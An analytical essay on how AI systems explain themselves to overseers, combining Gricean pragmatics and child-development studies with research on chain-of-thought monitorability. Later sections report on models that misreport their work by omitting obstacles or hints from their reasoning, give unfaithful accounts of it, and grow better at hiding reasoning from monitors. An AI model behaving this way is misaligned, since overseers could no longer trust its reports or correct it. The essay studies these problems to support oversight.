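In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, asks Alice why. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought, but Bob considers four possibilities equally likely: it needed only the thatch, only the drought, both, or either one. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But only the thatch bears directly on Bob's decision.

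Harding and colleagues give Bob 0 points for replacing the roof. If he keeps it, he loses a point if thatch can cause fires and gains one if it can't. They also let him make mistakes, at a rate that depends on a number β. With β = 1, their formula gives him a 62% chance of correctly choosing to replace the roof if he hears nothing. The chance rises to 73% if he hears about the thatch but falls to 58% if he hears about the drought, so Alice could make Bob less likely to choose correctly by telling him something true.

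Their account also covers listeners who don't know a word. Suppose Bob knows that a recent short circuit was the most noteworthy event of the year, but has never learned the term "short circuit". Alice would then explain a fire better by attributing it to "the most noteworthy event of the year", although most people would find that explanation strange.

Harding and colleagues conclude that modeling an explanation requires representing the listener's knowledge and the decisions he faces. This is a claim about what a theorist needs to say which explanation is best. A speaker might still find the best one by habit or luck. They also say that answering a "why?" question well requires the ability to tailor the answer to the listener, but they ran no new experiment on this. When the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, Harding and colleagues suggest she imagine someone who wants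 to be able to control the outcome. That imagined person is another stock listener, like the Bob who thinks nothing unusual is going on.

Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I explain*, tested whether people choose explanations according to what a listener can do with them. Their 590 participants took part in an imaginary game show with two switches. The blue switch came on 80% of the time and the orange one 20%. Both came on in the first round, and a teammate who did not know these probabilities asked the participant why they had won or lost a point. The participant could cite the blue switch, cite the orange one, or say that both explanations were equally good. The teammate could then influence one switch in the next round.

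The experiment's twelve conditions varied whether the outcome required both switches or just one, whether it was good or bad for the team, and which of three kinds of influence the teammate had. Suppose one switch is enough to win. If the teammate can raise a switch's chance of coming on by 20 percentage points, she should choose blue, which makes winning certain, over orange, which gives her an 88% chance. If she can instead set a switch's chance to 90%, she should choose orange, which gives her a 98% chance of winning, compared with 92% for blue. The first round is the same in both cases, but the more useful explanation of it is different.

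Participants did tend to cite the switch that the teammate would do best to influence. They also often said that both explanations were equally good, apparently because both switches had contributed. A model that combined usefulness with this kind of accuracy correlated with their choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. However, Kirfel and colleagues told participants exactly what the teammate knew, wanted and could do, so the experiment shows only that people use such information when they have it. An agent reviewing code would first have to find out what the maintainer was trying to decide.

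### Testing explanations on the people who receive them

The participants in both experiments only chose explanations, and nobody checked whether those explanations would have helped a real Bob or a real teammate. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) did check this in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*. They showed 50 people 24 maps each and asked them to write directions to a hidden treasure on every map, for a partner who could see only their immediate surroundings. This produced 1,200 explanations.

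Zhou and colleagues then built a simulated listener. A language model turned each explanation into a rough plan, and a planning program tried to follow it with the same restricted view. An explanation scored well if the program reached the treasure by a short path without having to go back and reinterpret the directions. The researchers used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map. Fifty new people rated these explanations, 150 others navigated with them, and 50 navigated without directions.

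People with directions took about 7.7 fewer steps than people without them, and each improvement in the directions' quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved about 3.7 steps. The simulated listener's scores also predicted how helpful people found the explanations, much better than length did. So a speaker who tried out explanations on a simulated listener could pick ones that help real people.

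That simulated listener was the same for everyone. Zhou and colleagues call it "largely static" and suggest that a better one would infer what each person knows from their behaviour. Its success with an explanation also sometimes failed to match people's ratings. It fell short of the researchers' threshold for doing well, a 70% success rate, with 15 explanations that people rated highly, most of which gave exact numbers of steps. It met the threshold with 19 that people did not rate highly. A speaker that relied on it completely might have discarded directions that people liked. Participants also used the directions only on the map the directions described, so the experiment measured whether explanations helped with that task, not whether understanding transferred to new cases.

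### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply similar ideas to language models in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They propose that people should learn about a model partly by talking to it. They call a method agentic interpretability if it proactively helps a person understand, over several turns of conversation, by developing and using a mental model of that person. This should in turn help the person form a better mental model of the language model. They contrast it with inspective interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internals without its cooperation.

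The mental model of the user can be explicit, such as a chart of what the person has and has not understood. It can also be implicit. Kim and colleagues count it as a form of mental modelling when a language model takes into account a user's earlier remark that she is unfamiliar with gravitational waves.

Kim and colleagues see the greatest promise in teaching people things that only machines have learned. For example, a chess program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can do alone, building up to an idea that no human has had. Researchers could test whether the player's understanding transfers by asking them to recognise the idea in new positions. The example is hypothetical, however, and they report no experiments.

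They concede that all this relies on the model being cooperative, and that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model is successfully deceiving people, because conversation may miss important behaviour. They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. In June 2025 they wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use that period to develop the method. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, since a deceptive model would struggle to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. Relying on cooperation is a serious limitation for an overseer, because part of her job is to notice when a system is not cooperating.

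Even a well-meaning speaker may use a listener model to leave things out. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) adds the listener's regret to the model of Alice and Bob. Participants played a doctor telling a dying patient whether a virus, heavy drinking in youth or both had caused the disease. About half said they took the patient's temperament into account. These participants gave the patient both pieces of information 56.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the others. If an insecure patient had the virus and had also drunk too much, they tended to mention only the virus. The dying patient could no longer act on the omitted information, but a maintainer could, so an agent that withheld information to spare her feelings about her own design would be failing her.

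*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises two other objections to explanation by conversation. The first is that what a person learns depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. The second is that a model's fluent account of its reasons may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Kim and colleagues had already acknowledged the first problem and suggested that the model write a report at the end of each conversation for others to check. They also accepted that models often do not know why they behave as they do. A more accurate picture of the user would not solve that second problem.

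### Necessary or only efficient?

Kim and colleagues ask whether the mental model of the user is necessary. They imagine a language model that tries to help at every turn but has no information about what the user wants or knows. It might explain simple concepts by putting a lot of computation into a single answer. For anything complex, they argue, it would depend on "luck or verbosity" and be inefficient. They compare it to a chatbot with no memory, whose user has to keep reminding it that she doesn't know string theory and only wants to be able to chat about it.

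This is an argument about efficiency. The agent relies on verbosity when it sends everyone the glossed message, and that worked for both the specialist and the novice. Kim and colleagues say elsewhere that simulating the listener is "likely necessary" for agentic interpretability, but the only reason they give is that it makes communication more efficient. Their broad definition of a mental model also makes it easier to claim that one is necessary. If remembering a user's remark is enough, almost any chatbot that can hold a conversation has a mental model of its user. The claim is interesting only if they mean something richer, and the example of the chatbot with no memory does not show that anything richer is needed.

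Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, studied a teacher who chooses examples for a learner without knowing how the learner represents the problem or which answers it is considering. They proved that this teacher can find good examples efficiently by interacting with the learner, but without interaction can do no better than giving random examples. This supports Kim and colleagues' emphasis on conversation. It does not show that teaching is impossible without a listener model, since a learner may still learn from random examples if there are enough of them. Also, few real explainers know as little about their listener as this teacher does. For example, an agent that reviews code knows at least that the maintainer can program.

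An explainer doesn't always need to find out exactly what a person believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a search-and-rescue robot that has to justify its route to a commander. The robot knows of four points on which her beliefs might differ from its own, so she could have any of 16 sets of beliefs. A "conformant" explanation justifies the route under all 16, and in this case three statements are enough. The robot needs to know the four points, but not which set of beliefs is hers. If it had missed a fifth point, its explanation could cover all 16 possibilities and still fail to convince her. This kind of explanation therefore works only if someone has correctly judged how much its readers' beliefs might differ.

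The case for necessity is stronger when the overseer has little time. If the maintainer has two minutes for each verdict, she can't finish a twenty-minute explanation, even if it would answer every question she could have. As with the ten glosses, something has to select what she reads, and the more overseers differ, the less a single selection will suit them all.

The system may not need a detailed model of the maintainer's mind to select an explanation. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) adapts the approach of Chakraborti and colleagues to cases where the system has no access to the user's model of the task. It proposes that the system learn a simple predictor of how each possible explanation would change what the user expects. This predictor is still a listener model, but it could be very simple. For the maintainer, it might contain little more than the fact that people stop being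 surprised by a rejection like this one when they hear that the service never rechecks permissions.

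## The case that a thin listener model, or none, is enough

A predictor that simple would record only how people react to a rejection, not what the maintainer believes. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people often communicate with a similarly thin model of one another. They argue that on the usual reading of Grice, speakers and listeners do far more thinking than communication requires, and point out that small children communicate long before they can do most of that thinking.

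### What the usual reading asks of a child

Moore finds that the usual reading requires three things of speaker and listener. They need a concept of belief, including the knowledge that beliefs can be false. They must make complicated inferences about what other people are trying to do. They must also follow thoughts about other thoughts, as in Sperber's reading of the tuber example, where the man has to track four nested states of mind.

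Infants start pointing things out to adults at around their first birthday, yet even much older children find it difficult to reason about nested mental states. In a study by Perner and Wimmer, six-year-olds could reason about one person's belief about another person's belief, but five-year-olds could not. Moore cites a study by Liddle and Nettle in which 10- and 11-year-olds did slightly better than chance at following three layers of mental states and no better than chance at four.

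The usual reading also makes it hard to explain how children learn about minds. They may learn partly by talking with people, since language gives them words such as "think" and "know" and a way to put one thought inside another. But they can't learn to reason about minds this way if they must already be able to do so to communicate at all. Grice himself worried that his analysis described "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature".

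### Moore's minimally Gricean acts

Moore keeps the three-part definition of meaning and argues that much simpler creatures can satisfy it. He calls their acts "minimally Gricean".

The definition requires a speaker to intend some response, but this can be looking at something or attending to it, rather than forming a belief. Moore thinks a speaker can intend this if she understands only that others pursue goals and that what they do depends on what they have and have not seen. Chimpanzees seem to understand this, since a subordinate chimpanzee prefers to eat food that a dominant one has not seen. Orang-utans and bonobos have also pointed to show a person where to find a hidden tool that the person needed to feed them.

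Moore accepts that working out what someone means can be very hard, but he thinks a creature could communicate in a limited way by understanding just a few simple messages, such as requests for food or grooming. Context can help too. In one experiment, chimpanzees who knew which tool another chimpanzee needed gave it the right one, even though its begging gesture did not indicate which.

To deal with the nested thoughts, Moore imagines a woman who has found a promising patch of ground while her companion, some distance away, is holding the digging tool. If she only points at the ground, he may not be looking, and if she only jumps up and down, he may not realise that she wants something from him, or what it is. It works better to catch his eye and then point. Moore calls the first step an act of address, by which she intends him to attend and respond to her gesture, and the second a sign,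 by which she intends him to look at the ground. Together these intentions satisfy the definition as long as she isn't trying to deceive him about them, because she wants a response and openly shows that she wants it. The man has to recognise two simple intentions one after the other, never one inside another. The woman has to have these intentions but doesn't need to think about them.

Moore's speaker has a listener model, but it contains only the listener's goals and a record of what he has seen. A code-reviewing agent could have a similar model if it knew that the maintainer was deciding whether to accept a change and it kept a log of the files she had opened. If she had never opened the file that handles permissions, the agent could direct her to it, and she might see for herself that the service has no recheck. But if she had opened the file last week and misread it, the log would record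 only that she had opened it, and the agent would have no reason to mention it. Moore accepts that creatures with no concept of false belief may be unable to make sense of what people do when they are mistaken. Correcting mistakes like the maintainer's is one of the main things an explanation has to do for an overseer.

### Does the minimal account describe communication?

Battich (2018), in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?*, objects that Moore has not properly connected the act of address to the sign. Suppose someone is hitting you, and you catch his eye and then move out of his reach. You have drawn his attention and then done something to change his behaviour, but you haven't told him anything. Battich thinks Moore's account would wrongly count this as communication. To exclude it, Battich says, we would have to add that you intend your address to let the other person recognise that you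 intend a response from him, which puts one intention back inside another.

Moore could reply that moving out of reach works whether or not the other person notices, whereas pointing achieves nothing unless somebody sees it. The woman in his example knows this, so she catches the man's eye. That would explain why her act is communication and yours is not, but not how a listener tells the two apart, which is harder to do without thinking about what the speaker has in mind.

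Battich also argues that Moore's account describes something too close to a code, in which sender and receiver follow fixed associations, as when a honeybee's dance directs other bees to food. The man with the digging tool might have learned to look at the ground whenever somebody stamps on it, without grasping that she is showing him tubers. Battich concentrates on Moore's remark that simple communicators might understand only signals with fixed and predictable uses, but Moore also allowed them to use context, as the chimpanzees with the tools did, so his account isn't limited to fixed signals. Still, a listener can respond correctly to a signal without understanding it. A maintainer who has learned to reject whatever the agent flags would make many good decisions but be no better at reviewing code on her own.

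### Recognising communication without reading minds

Other accounts depart further from Grice. Mussavifard (2023), in *Metarepresenting in communication*, describes a proposal that Richard Breheny made in 2006, when most psychologists thought that children under four could not represent false beliefs. Breheny suggested that young children recognise communication as a particular kind of action, as they might other kinds, and then look for whatever in the situation would make it relevant. Neither step requires them to think about the speaker's beliefs.

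Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy explains how children might recognise communication so early. They hold that infants are innately sensitive to signals including eye contact, the sing-song speech adults use with babies, and prompt responses to what the baby does. Infants take these signals to mean someone is communicating with them, and tend to treat what follows as general information about the world.

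In an experiment by Egyed and colleagues that Mussavifard reports, 18-month-olds watched an adult look pleased with one object and displeased with another. Either the same adult or a new one then asked them for an object. If the first adult had begun with signals such as eye contact, the infants tended to give the new adult the object the first had liked. They seemed to have learned that the object was good, not just that one person liked it. Their teacher's identity and opinions did not seem to matter much.

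Mussavifard goes further and argues that attributing intentions and beliefs to people would not be enough to explain how children understand communication. We can usually work out what someone intends from what her action does. If Mary pushes Peter into a chair, she probably wants him to sit down. But if she says an unfamiliar word to him, an infant watching them sees no effect, and can't infer Mary's intention from Peter's new belief. Mussavifard thinks that even an ape with perfect knowledge of other minds might mistake someone's miming for an attempt to drive away an insect. The infant needs the idea that an action can represent something else. With this idea, the infant can recognise that a gesture stands for something and look for what that is.

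The difference between these accounts is clearest in an example Mussavifard uses, in which Mary picks berries in front of Peter to show him they are edible.

| Account | What Peter has to grasp |
|---|---|
| Sperber | Mary intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that the berries are edible |
| Natural pedagogy, once he has recognised her signals | Mary intends him to believe that the berries are edible |
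| Moore, if she addresses him and points | Mary intends him to attend to her gesture, and intends him to look at the berries |
| Mussavifard | Mary is communicating that the berries are edible |

All four rows describe Peter, the listener, but a listener model belongs to the speaker. A baby may be able to learn from her father without thinking about his mind, even if he chooses what to show her by thinking about hers. Natural pedagogy and Mussavifard's proposal therefore give little reason to think an explainer can do without a listener model. They give a better reason to think an overseer could understand an AI system's explanation without first deciding whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

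Natural pedagogy does suggest one way a teacher's task could be easy. Babies know so little that an adult can assume they are ignorant of nearly everything and usually be right. Overseers know a great deal, and not all the same things, so explaining things to them on that assumption would waste much of their time. Babies also have good reason to trust their teachers. Mussavifard notes that this spares them from keeping what they hear separate from what they believe, as adults must when a speaker could be mistaken or lying.

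Two-year-olds may be good at learning general facts without yet choosing them to share with someone else. Lancaster University's *Registered Report on information transmission* describes an experiment in which Karadag, Bazhydai and Westermann gave two-year-olds boxes with buttons. One type of button had an effect that generalised from box to box, such as playing tunes, and the other type did not. When the children met a person who seemed to know nothing about the boxes, they showed no preference for sharing the information that generalised.

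### What toddlers know about their partners

The philosopher Robert Thompson, whose position Moore describes, defends the usual reading of Grice. He accepts that Gricean communication requires sophisticated thinking about other people but argues, against critics of that reading, that infants are capable of it. He relies on experiments since 2005 that seem to show infants responding to other people's false beliefs. The infants do not have to answer questions. Many of the experiments instead record where a child looks, on the assumption that she will look where she expects somebody to go.

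Researchers have had trouble repeating some of these results. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reports an attempt to repeat one of the most influential experiments. The method did not reliably get two-year-olds to predict a person's actions, so it could not show whether they understood the person's false belief. The researchers concluded that the original finding could no longer serve as evidence that infants have this ability, but they did not claim that infants lack it.

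Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested the simpler question of whether people distinguish someone who knows a fact from someone who doesn't. Many laboratories took part, including researchers who had reported successes and failures with earlier versions of the method. They showed 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months an animation in which one character chases another, who then hides. The chaser either knew the hiding place or didn't. An eye-tracker or webcam recorded whether people looked ahead to the exit near the hidden character, as they should if they expected the chaser to go there.

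The adults did this when the chaser knew the hiding place and showed no such preference when he did not. The toddlers looked towards the true hiding place in both cases. Lucie Zimmer, a co-author of the study, adds in her dissertation that they did so substantially more when the chaser did not know the hiding place, which was not the difference the researchers had predicted.

Toddlers who expected an ignorant chaser to search at random should not have looked more at the right place, and toddlers who ignored what the chaser knew should have looked there equally often in both conditions, unless the animations differed in some other way. Zimmer suggests that the timing of the two versions may have differed in a way that mattered, or that the task may have been too demanding. She thinks such an explanation is plausible because other studies have found that children of this age are sensitive to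 what people know. In pointing experiments by Liszkowski and colleagues and by Tauzin and colleagues, for example, infants adjusted their points to what an adult had seen. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or only failed to show it. Their result removes some of the support for Thompson's defence but does not show that he is wrong.

*Does communication-based belief attribution in 18-month-olds reflect an altercentric bias?* (2026) found that infants pointed more to an object's original location when a partner falsely believed it was still there than when she had a true belief. In the first two experiments, with 34 and 35 infants, the partner's belief came from what somebody communicated to her. A third experiment, with 35 infants, found a similar effect when her belief came from what she had seen.

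If the infants had been trying to correct their partner, they should have pointed to where the object really was. Instead, they seem to have been drawn towards her mistake, an effect psychologists call "altercentric". The researchers suspected that this effect had influenced the infants' own memories. In a fourth experiment, they waited for 34 infants to point spontaneously, then asked them directly where the object was. Infants who had pointed to the original location were unlikely to change their answer. In a fifth experiment, the researchers asked 28 infants only a direct question, and the infants searched the original location more often when the partner had a false belief.

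These results support Thompson, since they are evidence that 18-month-olds register another person's belief even when it is false. But an infant who has partly adopted her partner's mistake can't use it to decide what to tell the partner. To be useful to a speaker, a listener model has to keep the listener's beliefs separate from the speaker's own. The researchers suggest that infants may hold both sets of beliefs at once and that both affect their behaviour, which would allow them to succeed on other occasions. Infants of the same age did succeed in Tauzin and colleagues' experiment with the swapped objects, perhaps because they wanted the toy and so concentrated on where it really was.

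### Adults in a hurry

Adults can think about what other people believe, but they may not always do so when they speak. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, asked people to describe a shape on a screen to a listener. The speaker could also see a second shape, such as a larger circle next to the circle she had to describe. In some trials she knew the listener could see the second shape too, and in others she knew he could not. Calling a circle "the small one" makes sense only if the listener can see the larger one.

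In Horton and Keysar's experiment, speakers who had time compared one shape with another more often if the listener could see both. When they had to start speaking quickly, this difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what to say from their own point of view, then check the plan against what the listener knows and adjust it if they have time. But speakers may normally consider the listener from the start and just do it less well under time pressure. The experiment shows that common ground is easy to neglect, but it is weaker evidence that speakers consider the listener only after planning what to say.

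Even if Horton and Keysar are right, their speakers needed a listener model to notice that "the small one" would confuse somebody who could see only one circle. An agent could likewise draft its reasons for a verdict without thinking about the maintainer and then revise them for her, but the revision would be limited by how accurately the agent judged what she knows.

### Asking instead of predicting

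Perhaps speakers can manage with little or no model of their listeners because listeners say when they don't understand. Conversation researchers use "repair" to mean what happens when a listener asks "Who?" or "What do you mean?" and the speaker tries again. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) examined informal conversation in 12 languages and found that listeners asked for a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. If a quick question can fix a misunderstanding, the speaker may not need to predict it.

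Repair can also be very simple. Moore suggests that a creature with some insight into communication would respond differently to different kinds of failure. It would try harder to get its partner's attention if the partner had not seen a gesture, and try a different gesture if the partner had seen the first one but misunderstood it. To do this, it only needs to tell whether its partner noticed the gesture and whether the partner responded as it wanted.

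Letting the reader ask questions is a good answer to part of the case for a detailed listener model. A reader without time for a definition of every technical term could ask about the ones he did not know, and the agent would not have to guess which they were. Human tutors may rely on questions in the same way, since they often misjudge what a pupil has misunderstood.

But a listener asks for a repair only when she notices a problem. She can easily notice an unfamiliar term, but not a false belief, because it feels true to her. If the agent rejects the ten-minute delay and the maintainer wrongly believes that the service rechecks permissions every minute, she will probably object, and the agent can correct her. Suppose instead that the agent approves a different change because the file it affects contains only public information, and the maintainer agrees only because she thinks the recheck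 makes the change safe. Neither notices a problem, so the agent doesn't correct her, and the following week she may approve a similar change to a file of private records.

The agent could look for hidden misunderstandings by asking her why she agrees, or what she would do about the private records. If it used what it learned about her beliefs to decide what to say next, it would be building a listener model as it went. So repair lets an explainer start with a thin model and add to it only when a problem appears. But repair takes more of the listener's time than a correct prediction would, and it depends on somebody looking for the problems she can't see.

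### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters some of what it had learned. Been Kim, one of the researchers, also led the proposal for agentic interpretability. Unlike the chess tutor described in that proposal, AlphaZero had no information about the players and did not talk to them.

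The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions that called for the concept. They tested whether it was new by comparing the patterns in AlphaZero's own games with those in human games, and kept concepts that the human games captured less well.

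Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the selected concepts without help. After studying puzzles that came with AlphaZero's moves, they solved new ones based on the same concepts, again without help. All four did better on the final set than on the first.

This design comes close to measuring transfer of understanding, because the final puzzles were new and the players had to solve them alone. However, the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It could also have been luck, since all four players would improve one time in 16 if each were equally likely to do better or worse the second time. The study is promising evidence that people can learn from a machine that does not model them, but it is too small to show how much they learn.

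The study also used a thin listener model. The human games represented what chess players already know, and the weaker version of AlphaZero represented what a learner could pick up from examples. Both count as a listener model because the researchers used them to select material before any lesson began, which affected what the grandmasters saw. But they represented only chess players in general and a non-human student, and contained nothing about what any of the four grandmasters found difficult.

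The grandmasters also had to find the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves themselves, because the moves came with no explanation. A beginner shown the same moves would probably have learned very little. The maintainer may be a good enough programmer to learn from bare examples of what the agent accepts and rejects, but an overseer who knows less about the subject than the system does will often need someone to choose examples she can follow. Schut and colleagues did not compare their method with lessons designed for each player, so we can't tell from their results how much even a grandmaster would gain from a tutor who knew his weaknesses.

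### Obstacles that a model leaves out

Designers can sometimes use a general instruction to supply the missing knowledge about listeners. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

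An omission like this could seriously mislead an overseer. Suppose the agent reviewing code can't run a security test because a file is missing, and reports only that it found no problems. The report may be true, but a maintainer who expects the agent to follow the maxim of quantity will take it to mean that the change passed.

The agent doesn't need to know anything about this particular maintainer to avoid misleading her. Almost anyone who relies on a report wants to know what its author couldn't do, so one instruction can serve every user. OpenAI's result is thus a practical example of designers doing some of a system's listener modelling for it.

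The result does not show why the models left the obstacles out. They may not have registered that users would want to know, in which case the instruction supplied a missing fact about their listeners. Or they may have had that information and not acted on it. If so, the instruction changed their priorities, and their listener model was not the problem. Either way, obstacles are an easy case for a general rule, because OpenAI could tell in advance that nearly every user would want to hear about them. It could not have written an instruction telling the agent that this maintainer mistakenly believes there is a recheck.

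## The case that overseers need evidence they can check

OpenAI found those omissions in tests, where it could compare a model's report with what had happened. A maintainer usually has only the report, so she can't tell whether it leaves something out.

Some researchers therefore think that cooperative speech is the wrong model for oversight. Grice's listener works out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is contributing to a purpose they share. An overseer can't start by assuming this of an AI system, because she has to find out whether it is true. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Kim and colleagues partly accepted this argument, conceding that conversation may be the wrong tool for studying a model that is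 successfully deceiving people.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By this definition, a system could be highly monitorable without trying to communicate.

### Symptoms and testimony

Grice's two kinds of meaning help explain what overseers gain from evidence they can check. Spots mean measles because they are a symptom of it, while a patient who says "I have measles" is giving testimony, and he could be lying or mistaken. The doctor could also mistake a heat rash for measles, but nobody produced the rash to deceive her.

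A measurement of a model's internals is like a symptom because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can study these directly, an approach Kim and colleagues call inspective interpretability. A probe is a simple formula that estimates one property from an activation, such as whether the text is in French. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer.

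By contrast, a model's answer to "Why did you reject this change?" is something like testimony. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a case in which a model's account of its reasoning didn't match how it reached its answer. Attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school.

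Testimony can be more informative than symptoms. A doctor may learn more by asking a patient where it hurts than by taking his temperature. The thermometer's advantage is that its errors don't depend on what the doctor would like to hear.

### Written reasoning can be either

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Whether this text is a symptom or testimony depends on whether the model uses it to reach the answer. Suppose a pupil multiplies 347 by 28 on paper. Her working is how she gets the answer, so a teacher can see from it where she went wrong. If she does the sum in her head and then writes out some working because the teacher insists on it, the page is only her account of what she did, even though it could look identical.

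Barez and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference. A claim in the reasoning is causally relevant only if the answer depends on it, so researchers can replace the claim with its opposite and see whether the answer stays the same. For example, they could edit the agent's reasoning to say that the service does not reuse old permissions. If the agent still rejected the change, stale permissions would not have been its reason, or at least not a necessary one. Barez and colleagues also require that each step be sound and that the reasoning include everything relevant that led to the answer.

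Models have often failed these tests. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Models often chose whatever was in that position, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In another, researchers included a suggested answer in the question. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models have also miscalculated a length as 16 in their reasoning and then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment, so something outside the text must have corrected the mistake.

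These results come from older models, on questions they could often answer without writing much down. A model's written reasoning is better evidence when the task is too hard to do without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' reasoning as a safety measure alongside existing ones, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that, in almost every setting it studied, monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models were poor at controlling what they wrote when reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

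Both of these sources of reassurance are now weaker. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps and, in tests, are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when explicitly told to. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning.

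Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied where these two abilities come from. Models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over its written reasoning, and so can training on text that models produced. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

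### How training could turn a symptom into testimony

If developers reward the code-reviewing agent only for correct verdicts, training favours whatever reasoning helps it reach them. But if they also reward it when a reviewer finds its reasoning sensible, the agent could earn that reward by reasoning sensibly, or by deciding on other grounds and writing something that looks sensible. The reviewer sees only the text, so the agent would earn the same reward either way. If training produces the second behaviour, the text is shaped by its effect on a reader. That makes it more like Grice's drawing than his photograph, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

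The same could happen to other kinds of evidence. If developers rewarded a model whenever a probe gave a reassuring reading, the model might just get good at producing such readings.

But training on reasoning does not have to make it worse as evidence. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

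information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

For example, if the agent rejects half of all changes, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each verdict. Reasoning that always makes the verdict clear provides the whole bit, while reasoning that leaves her 90% sure of the verdict each time provides about 0.53 bits.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method uses no monitor, so a model can't earn the reward by satisfying one. However, an agent that wrote only "I will reject this" before every rejection would also provide the full bit of information, without telling the maintainer why. Another of Bakker and Anwar's findings is therefore important. In models whose reasoning had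 not been degraded, the training made the reasoning matter more to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

### Natural language autoencoders

A model's reasoning can show an overseer only what the model writes down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for turning the activations themselves into text. It works as follows:

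1. The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. A second network, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
3. A third network, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
4. The researchers compare the rebuilt activation with the original. The closer the match, the more they reward the verbalizer. They also adjust the reconstructor so that it would do better with that description.

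Both of the added networks start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The researchers score the pair by how much of the variation between activations it captures:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.10 and the reconstructor's error is 0.03, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The networks in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

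This objective doesn't include a human reader. It rewards the verbalizer for clarity, and even for truth, only to the extent that they help the reconstructor. In principle, the two networks could develop a private code.

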